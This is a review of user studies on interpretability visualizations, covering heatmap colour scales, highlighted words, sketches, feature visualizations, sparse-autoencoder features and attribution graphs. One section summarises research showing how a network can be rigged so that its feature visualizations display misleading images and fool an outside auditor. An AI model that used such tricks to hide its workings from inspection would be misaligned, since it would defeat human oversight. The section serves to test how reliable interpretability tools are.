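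| Colour scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The gap was larger with Cividis, the accessible scale, than with BWR. One possible reason is that Cividis is sequential, so it has no obvious neutral colour to separate the positive and negative scores of layer-wise relevance propagation. Switching from BWR to Cividis therefore changed the type of scale as well as its accessibility.

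The statistics also don't fully support the conclusions. Labarta and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ between colour scales, but their published tests only compare people with and without impairments within each scale. The paper also gives the same group sizes for every scale, but with groups that large, a gap of 0.46 would have a far smaller p-value than the reported 0.0016. The results for Cividis and Coolwarm probably come from fewer people than reported.

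Labarta and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the experiment validates CUE, their model of how people get from perceiving an explanation to interpreting it. They argue that poor legibility made the heatmaps harder to perceive and comprehend for people with impairments, while interpretation stayed stable. But people with impairments may feel less confident about any picture, whatever its colours, so legibility may not have caused the difference between the groups. Accuracy was also so close to chance that it could hardly have fallen further, so its stability is weak evidence that interpretation was unaffected.

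It is also hard to see which result would have counted against the CUE model. A drop in accuracy along with confidence would have supported the idea that problems with perception carry through to interpretation, but when accuracy didn't drop, the researchers concluded that interpretation was "decoupled" from the earlier steps. The results are compatible with CUE, but they also fit a simpler account in which people with impairments find coloured pictures more tiring and nobody learns much from these heatmaps. A stronger test would compare the three scales directly among colour-blind people, using questions about the heatmap that have right answers.

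### Highlighted words

Text makes it easier to separate the effect of colour from that of content, because researchers can give any word any score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave random scores to the words in 150 sentences from online reviews. They told 50 crowd workers that an AI had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and that darker red marked words with more influence. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

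If people read only the colour, nothing else about the word should affect their ratings. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Colour had by far the largest effect, but several irrelevant factors also mattered:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
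- **Sentence length.** The same colour got lower ratings in longer sentences.
- **Order.** Ratings rose over the course of the experiment, perhaps because people started cautiously to leave room for stronger colours.
- **Emotional tone.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly judging what would matter to them.
- **Rank.** A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence had stronger colours.

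The participants' comments support some of these explanations. One person rated a full stop 3 even though it was red, because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. People made a similar mistake with Xuan and colleagues' bar charts of disease risk.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI. Word length, sentence length and order affected the ratings again, and capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role now did too. Rank had no significant effect, and emotional tone wasn't included. In a third experiment, 60 people saw real scores, which the researchers calculated with integrated gradients for a model that classifies reviews. Word length and rank had significant effects again, but sentence length and order did not. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that affected the ratings in all three experiments.

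The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences in ordinary colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart. To correct the colours, a program used the first experiment's results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker. The bar chart was separate from the text and gave every word the same amount of space, and its top and bottom served as fixed reference points.

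Bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours removed the effect of order, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to remove.

Bars are a safer remedy than corrected colours. The correction can give two words with the same score different shades, so a colour key would be wrong and would mislead careful readers. The correction also relies on the average responses of English speakers reading reviews, and the German results suggest that it would need recalculating for other languages and tasks.

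Correcting one word at a time has a further limit, because the colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" tended to make "York" seem more important, because people treat the two as a unit. A strongly coloured neighbour that didn't form a phrase with the word tended to make it seem less important. Both kinds of effect appeared again with SHAP values, but in phrases the influence came from the neighbour on the right instead of the left. It would be hard to design a general correction for effects that change in this way.

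People may not want to use bars, despite their advantage in accuracy. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study. The software marked words using a model's attention weights, shown as background colour, text darkness or a bar under each word. The experts rated how much the marked words helped, from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Bars were also the most frustrating format, scoring 49, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text.

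The two findings are compatible because Schuff and colleagues measured whether word length distorted how people read the scores, while Carvallo and colleagues measured whether people found the marks helpful. The bars also differed, and a line under every word clutters an abstract more than a separate chart clutters one short sentence. Only five experts took part, so their preference may not be typical. None of the formats did well, whereas the experts rated the model's stated probability above 4 on average. Changing how the weights are drawn can't help much if the experts have no use for the weights or if the weights don't reflect what drove the model's output.

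### Sketches seen for a fraction of a second

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaced heatmaps with line drawings to show what matters in a region, because a heatmap shows only where the region is.

Their system, SketchXplain, explains a model that recognizes facial expressions. It first predicts which muscle movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses Grad-CAM to locate them. It then extracts fine lines from the photograph, including wrinkles, and favours those in the important areas. Finally, it adjusts 24 curved strokes until they resemble both the photograph and the predicted expression. It measures the resemblance with CLIP, a model that can compare pictures with words.

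Zhang and colleagues tested how much people could take in at a glance. Each of 176 participants completed 72 trials. In each trial, a picture appeared for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, with random lines shown before and after it. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three muscle movements. The researchers counted an expression as correct if it matched the AI's answer. Guessing would have matched it 16.7% of the time.

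At 33 milliseconds, people did better with the sketches than with the original photographs. With more time, the photographs did best. Among the other pictures, the sketches gave the best recall of muscle movements at every longer duration. Heatmaps did worst on both measures. With heatmaps, longer viewing didn't help people recognize the expression, and they mostly answered "neutral" whatever the AI had predicted.

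The poor result for heatmaps is unsurprising, because participants saw them without the photograph. A heatmap marks places in an image, so without the image it is a set of blobs. The researchers left the photograph out to measure what each picture conveyed by itself, which is reasonable for sketches but isn't how people use heatmaps. A photograph that showed only the important regions, which is a fairer comparison, did better than the heatmap, but people recalled fewer muscle movements with it than with the sketches.

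In a smaller study, ten people without medical training described their reasoning aloud as they looked at photographs of skin lesions with the different pictures laid over them. They looked for signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, such as an uneven shape, a ragged border or several colours. Some of the overlays created false signs. One participant saw uneven colour in a lesion because the software had greyed out part of the photograph. A simpler type of sketch left out half of another lesion, which made it look asymmetrical. Participants thought SketchXplain's lines matched the lesion more closely, but one said the lines took longer to understand than a plain outline.

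### Why a clearer picture may not explain the model better

Drawing choices clearly affect how well people read the scores. Schuff and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they controlled the scores and could check which other factors influenced participants' ratings. But their first two experiments used random scores and no model, so participants could have read every colour perfectly without learning anything about an AI.

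The glance test has a similar limitation. The photographs did best when people had enough time, although a photograph is only the model's input and doesn't explain its prediction. At 33 milliseconds, a plain outline of the facial features also beat the photograph, and the outline doesn't depend on the model's prediction. The test therefore measures how quickly people recognize an expression, not how well they understand why the model chose it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they asked people which expression the picture conveyed rather than what the AI would predict.

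SketchXplain's drawing method may even make the model's mistakes harder to notice. If the model wrongly labels a sad face "happy", the program adjusts the strokes towards both the photograph and "happy". The result could be a clear, quickly recognized sketch that makes the wrong label look right. The effect may be slight, because the label has little weight and the program drops it for the last part of the process. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could spot the model's errors. They call the sketches a "rationalization", because the program draws them with steps outside the original classifier.

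An ordinary heatmap can mislead people in the same way even when it is drawn correctly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "grass" for a photograph of a beagle. If the highlighted area happens to match the dog, viewers will probably conclude that the model answered "beagle". Better colours would make the match easier to see and could make viewers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

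## Experiments on pictures of what a model's internal units respond to

Feature visualizations are synthetic images that a program optimizes to activate one unit inside a network, whereas heatmaps explain single outputs. A unit is usually a learned filter, and its activation is the filter's average response across the image.

Searching a dataset for photographs that activate the unit would be simpler than optimizing an image, but *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to occur with the cause. Dog eyes, for example, usually appear on dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic image with eyes but no face would suggest that the eyes are enough. But the constraints on the optimization also shape the image, so some of what it shows may not cause the activation.

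### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much these images help people predict a unit's behaviour. They used the image classifier Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each unit, participants saw example images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. This task is a form of forward simulation in which people predict the response of a unit inside the network instead of the final output.

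Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

Photographs had an advantage across different units and people. Researchers often illustrate papers with units that have especially clear visualizations, but choosing such units raised accuracy only slightly, and not significantly. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about this type of network did no better than laypeople. Participants who saw only one example image got 65% right with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

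These figures are close to the best that people could do, because the researchers chose test photographs with extreme activations. The photographic examples also had an advantage. They came from the same dataset as the test photographs and had activations that were extreme in the same way, so participants could look for a general resemblance. If a unit responds to fur, for example, the examples and the correct answer may all show dogs. A participant who wrongly decides that the unit detects dogs will then still choose correctly.

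### A test of causes

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this kind of matching helps less. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and two copies of it, each with a square covering part of the picture. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If both copies show a dog, knowing that the unit responds to dogs is little help, because participants need to know which part of the dog affects the activation most.

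The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected results from 50 people for each of five conditions:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no examples

People without examples were right 60% of the time, compared with about 67% for those with synthetic images and 66% to 67% for those with the other three kinds of example. Two of the researchers also completed every trial, and no kind of example was clearly best for them either, so the similar scores probably aren't due to careless participants.

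Even without knowing anything about the unit, people reach the 60% baseline because they can guess that covering the main object will matter more than covering a patch of sky. Synthetic images add about seven percentage points to that baseline. Most of the 17-point gain over chance therefore comes from common sense.

The experiment does not support the idea that synthetic images are better at revealing causes. However, the task may have been too hard for any set of examples to help much, since even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch, did no better than ordinary ones.

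### Larger models and harder questions

Larger models might have units that are easier to understand, because a network with more units could use a separate one for each thing it detects. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million.

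The experiment again used the simpler task of choosing between two photographs. Participants had to complete practice trials correctly before starting. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. Each unit was judged by 30 people.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images for every model on which the researchers compared the two. The researchers didn't make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they had doubts about the available method.

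The one model that stood out had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Its synthetic images helped people more than those from the ordinary version of the same network, but photographs still helped far more.

The study is good evidence that units don't automatically become clearer as models grow, at least within the range of sizes tested. But the largest model had only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A vision model with 22 billion parameters already existed, but the researchers could not test it because its developers had not released it.

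A follow-up test on two of the models gave a more worrying result for anyone who relies on these pictures. The researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographic examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to understand in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

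The harder task would be unfair if units responded most strongly to one thing and slightly less strongly to something different. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which could indicate such a split, and found none. Participants had apparently learned what units respond to most strongly, but not how they behave otherwise.

### Making a picture show something else

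The experiments so far measured how useful feature visualizations are when nobody is trying to deceive the viewer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything.

Their method relies on a difference between feature visualizations and photographs: a visualization starts as random noise and never looks much like a photograph. The researchers trained a small classifier that distinguished photographs from these synthetic images with more than 99% accuracy. They then built a new unit that used the classifier as a switch. When the network received a photograph, the new unit copied an existing unit that responds to feathers. When it received a synthetic image, the new unit copied one that responds to doughnuts. A visualization of the new unit would therefore show doughnuts, although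 in photographs the unit responded only to feathers.

Adding such a switch to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 let researchers shuffle all the layer's visualizations or make units display the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the normal range. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

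A company could use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this may rarely be realistic. Their scenario also assumes that the auditor can't change the settings of the visualization method. They mainly wanted to show that a network can process synthetic images and photographs in entirely different ways.

### A check on ordinary networks

They then looked for the same problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. Each unit in the last layer of Inception V1 stands for one class, such as "cat", so we know what it should respond to. If the visualization of the cat unit shows what the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

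The researchers scored the similarity of activations at each layer. A score of 1 means that the visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another. A score of 0 means that it is only as similar as photographs of a different class are. The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the picture for "cat" resembled photographs of cats no more than it resembled photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The scores rose only in the last third.

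Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs, which may be slightly too strong. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because many contain sky. A picture that isolated the cause of a unit's activation should leave out the sky, so we should expect some loss of similarity. Scores near 0 in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects, are harder to explain this way. Like the randomization tests for heatmaps, this test can cast doubt on a visualization but cannot prove that it is reliable.

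### What the extremes of a function can tell you

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what pictures of this kind can guarantee. A feature visualization shows the image for which a unit's activation is highest, and a companion picture can show the image for which it is lowest. Suppose the highest activation is 1 and the lowest is 0, and someone has to predict the activation for a new image. A person who always answers 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5:

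largest possible error = (1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5

According to the theorem, the pictures cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. For any method of interpreting them, there is another possible unit with exactly the same two pictures for which the method is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. Knowing that the unit belongs to a trained neural network does not help. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

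Pictures of a unit's two extremes can guarantee correct predictions about its response to other images only if much more is known about the unit. For example, if its activation is a linear function of a single number, the two extremes determine every value in between. If the activation is known to change only slowly as the image changes, the pictures can at least show which extreme it is closer to.

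The theorem covers the worst case, including units that behave very strangely between their extremes, and real units may be more regular. Borowski and colleagues' participants got 82% right with synthetic images, but those test photographs were at the extremes. In the 2023 study, accuracy fell almost to chance when the photographs were a little less extreme. The theorem gives reason to expect trouble in this range.

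Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too. Real examples can also mislead, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

### Sparse autoencoders for images

Another possible reason for the disappointing results is that single units are the wrong thing to draw. *Feature Visualization* describes one unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and no single picture could sum it up. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) examines whether to study individual units or patterns spread across many units.

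A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding such patterns, is a second, smaller network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of learned features. It usually has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few should be active for any one input. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing, such as water or branches. To see what a feature responds to, they usually look at the inputs that activate it most.

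Researchers often judge these features by how well they reconstruct the original activations or how few are active at once, without asking people whether they can understand the features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) includes a small user study. Participants saw five bird photographs that strongly activated a feature, each divided into a grid of 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random.

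The study covered only two features, one for branches and one for water. Most participants identified both, but they found it harder to predict where each feature would be active. The correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma, a language model given captions of the squares instead of the images, scored 0.66 and 0.88.

The human scores probably make the features look clearer than they are. The researchers recruited 21 people but excluded the five whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". The pictures may have failed to help those five people. The two features were also among the most active and had simple names. Nobody did the same task with the network's ordinary units, so the study can't show that a sparse autoencoder makes a network easier to understand.

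Chiaburu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for people. Across 14 photographs, the model's scores and the human scores correlated at 0.62. With so few photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Other automated measures gave conflicting results, so a researcher could favour either kind of unit by choosing the measure. On bird photographs, the features from one sparse autoencoder scored higher than the network's ordinary units on how well Gemma predicted their activations (0.35 against 0.28), but lower on how similar the images that activate each one are to one another (0.050 against 0.060).

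### Pages of text that activate a feature

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find features in language models. They usually display each feature as a page of text passages that activate it, with darker highlighting on the words that activate it most. Another language model often writes a short description of the feature, such as "references to mathematics". One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually check the descriptions too. The public website *Neuronpedia* has many of these pages.

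In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that brings people back into this process. For each feature, it shows passages from four levels of activation, not just the strongest, which should help people avoid learning only the extremes. It also shows descriptions from three language models and highlights where they agree.

Three interpretability experts each used the tool for about two hours on a set of 16,384 features. They decided whether the descriptions matched the passages and, if not, what had gone wrong. Each expert labelled 138 to 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and software extended these judgements to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good descriptions. The most common fault was "noisy activation", meaning that the passages had no clear pattern.

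The researchers then compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a score that weights each type of label equally and has a maximum of 1, the experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The labels that the software extended from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so the 45% to 51% figure is very rough.

Human judgement was most useful for finding noisy features. A rule based only on automated scores found 10% of them and classified most of the rest as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the extended labels, found between 67% and 87%, but also rejected more of the features labelled as well explained in the reference set.

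The order in which people read a page may matter as well. One expert read the descriptions before the passages. For one feature, the descriptions suggested the word "missing", and the expert found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate. On closer reading, the passages contained phrases such as "citation omitted", which expressed the same idea in different words. This expert later reversed three judgements of this kind. The two experts who usually read the passages first did not have this problem. With only three people, this could be a difference between individuals, but randomizing the order would be an easy way to test it.

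Some faults could not be seen on a single page. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate, and an expert noticed the odd division only by comparing the two pages.

*DECODE* is a case study of a tool. No group worked without the highlighting or the descriptions, so the study can't show how much either contributed. No study seems to have measured whether readers can predict a feature's activation better from a page with these additions than from a plain list of passages. The experiments by Schuff and colleagues suggest that the highlighting could mislead readers, since irrelevant properties such as word length affected how important a coloured word seemed. But those participants were judging a word's influence on an output, not the activation of a feature.

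Automated scores are a weak substitute for such experiments. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can fail to separate a trained language model from one with random weights. A good score therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features inside a language model influence one another and the next word. The points are features active for a particular prompt, and the lines show estimated influence. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might show features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which lead to the answer "Austin".

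A raw attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, so someone has to combine related ones into named groups to make it readable. This can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping and compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated.

Two tests of the feature groups used a language model as the judge. In both, the judge first read a description of a group. In one test, it then had to pick the group's member from ten features. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group.

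| Grouping | Picked the right feature | Identified the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By a language model (50 most influential features) | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance level | 10% | 50% |

The language model's groups did as well as the human ones or better. But a group that is easy to recognize from its description isn't necessarily the most useful for understanding the graph. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that these tests leave out the prompt and the surrounding features, which people also consider. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too broad to show how the model worked out the answer.

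A test with 100 questions like the Dallas one gives stronger evidence that the groups mean something. For 97 of the questions, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing this group inside the model made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the correct answer more likely.

Even a well-labelled graph may wrongly predict the effect of changing a feature. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one feature at a time in small language models and compared the effect on the next layer's features with the graph's prediction. The autoencoders in this study keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so switching one off can make others active. In 74% to 89% of cases, an inactive feature became active or an active one dropped out. A standard graph includes only features that were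 active at the start, so it omits those that become active after the change.

On one model, the standard graph's typical error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's revised graph, which recalculates which features are active, reduced the error to 0.121, but it was worse than the standard graph at predicting the effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Which graph is better therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model's features or its output.

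Neither paper tested readers, and there seems to be no study of how well people understand attribution graphs. Researchers could test this by showing people a graph, asking them to predict what would happen if one feature were switched off, and comparing their predictions with what the model does. A baseline group could see the same features as a list, without the lines between them.

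## Experiments on what heatmaps tell viewers about a model

Reading a heatmap's colours correctly is useful only if it teaches the viewer something about the model. In an early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. People trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that marked the background. But the bias was obvious, and everyone had already judged the same predictions without explanations, so some of the change could have come from simply reconsidering them. Later experiments used harder tasks and separate comparison groups, and heatmaps helped in only some of them.

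### The picture or the caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether heatmaps can show viewers a simple fact about a network, namely whether it relies on the picture or the caption. They trained networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word printed on them. The word always named the object in one network's training photographs and was always random in another's. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was using the picture.

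Fifty people then saw integrated gradients or SmoothGrad heatmaps for one of these two networks, four photographs at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw heatmaps for the network with accurate captions thought the caption mattered more. This may be because integrated gradients heatmaps let the image show through, so high-contrast lettering may stand out whether or not the network uses it. Whenever one heatmap method gave people the right impression, the other did not, and a viewer cannot tell which to believe.

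Kim and colleagues introduced an alternative called TCAV, which calculates how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. Its scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But the participants never saw these scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand TCAV better than heatmaps. TCAV also had an advantage in this experiment, because someone had already thought to test "caption" as a concept.

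### Predicting the network's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used forward simulation in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asking 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph whose result they were predicting.

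People who saw heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14 photographs. Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference, and neither the heatmaps nor the scores made people more confident.

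Participants found the network's mistakes the hardest to predict. Across all participants, 79.4% of their predictions were right when the network correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it detected one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. People expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

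The heatmaps did seem to help with these mistakes. For the photographs with missed animals, the published figures imply that success rose from about 30% without heatmaps to 44% with them. For correct detections, it was about 79% either way. Müller's review of 68 heatmap studies similarly found that in tasks about the AI, the benefits were usually limited to its incorrect predictions. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about each type of outcome, partly because the test included no photographs for which the network correctly reported that an animal was absent.

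Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a heatmap could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or its outline, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. People without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. The researchers conclude that heatmaps help people notice specific features that matter to the network. This is plausible, but the measure only counts the kinds of features people named, not whether the network used them. The heatmaps may also have drawn attention away from colour or lighting when those mattered.

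### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Comparing how useful heatmaps are for different purposes takes more than one experiment with cats and horses. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the same test in three situations. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks.

- **Detecting a bias.** The model classified huskies and wolves by the background.
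- **Learning an expert's distinction.** The model separated two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to learn about details such as veins and edges.
- **Understanding errors.** The model often confused two species of fox, the kit fox and the red fox.

Participants saw five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times. Each group's training photographs came with heatmaps from one of six methods, or with nothing. A further group saw maps of the parts of a photograph that naturally catch the eye, calculated without the model. This group was a test of whether any coloured map would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention. No one saw heatmaps during the tests. For the huskies and the foxes, the model was wrong on half the photographs,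 so people couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps. For the huskies, people with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% over the three tests and people without heatmaps averaged 61.6%:

82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34

A score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. Stars mark scores that were significantly better than having no heatmap.

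| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching areas (no model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM scored much higher than the other methods on the huskies, perhaps because a coarse blob is enough to mark a patch of snow. The plain gradient was among the weakest methods on the huskies but tied for the best score on the leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both.

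Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the maps of eye-catching areas lowered people's accuracy. They did for the huskies and foxes, but with the leaves, people shown these maps did slightly better than people shown no maps.

### Three possible reasons for the failure

The researchers used the deletion test to check whether the heatmaps for the foxes were less faithful to the model, and these heatmaps did not score unusually badly. For the huskies and leaves, the methods that helped people least were among the most faithful by this measure.

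This result is a good reason not to choose a heatmap method for human use by its deletion score alone. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores depend heavily on the filler and may have ranked the methods wrongly. Baer and colleagues tested the importance of faithfulness more directly by controlling how correct the heatmaps were.

The heatmaps might also have been too complicated to understand. The researchers estimated complexity by how much a standard image format could compress each heatmap, since simpler images compress into smaller files. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the pattern was unclear for the leaves, and the heatmaps for the foxes were not unusually complex.

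Third, a heatmap may show where the important evidence is but not what it is. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes, using a program whose results roughly match human judgements. The more alike these areas were, the less the heatmaps helped, and for the foxes the areas were very similar with every method.

If a heatmap marks the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ears' shape or colour matters, and can't predict the model's answer for a new fox. With the huskies, the highlighted areas contain snow in one class and grass in the other, so viewers can see the difference.

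The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. The study covered only three pairs of classes, which differed in many other ways. The researchers chose the foxes because the model often confused them, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples. A stronger test would use many pairs of classes and vary how similar they look while keeping the model's error rate the same.

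### Showing what is there as well as where

Heatmaps don't show properties of the whole image, such as a sepia tint. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that heatmaps are almost blank when a network misses an object, because there is little evidence to show. Heatmaps also don't show how much the output would change if a feature were absent, or whether two features matter only in combination.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that cuts photographs into pieces and looks for recurring patterns in a network's responses to them. For each pattern, called a concept, the viewer sees typical pieces and a separate heatmap of where the concept appears. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. The two concepts that most influenced the classification looked like dirt and ski trousers,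 which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the benchmark with the huskies, leaves and foxes, and it significantly improved people's results in two of the three situations. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested concepts and counterfactual images on artificial pictures whose biases the researchers could control. Both kinds of explanation can show what matters as well as where it is, but Colin and colleagues report that neither helped people identify the biased features better than having no explanation. Showing what matters therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help, perhaps because viewers still have to work out for themselves what a group of image pieces has in common.

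### Several sufficient regions

A single heatmap can also hide that a model has more than one way of reaching its answer. A network might recognize a goldfinch from its head alone or from its wing alone. A heatmap that gives each region one score can't show that either is enough, and viewers may think the network needs both.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into 49 squares and searched for the smallest groups of squares that, on their own, gave the network at least 90% of the confidence it had in its answer for the whole photograph. For about 80% of photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough.

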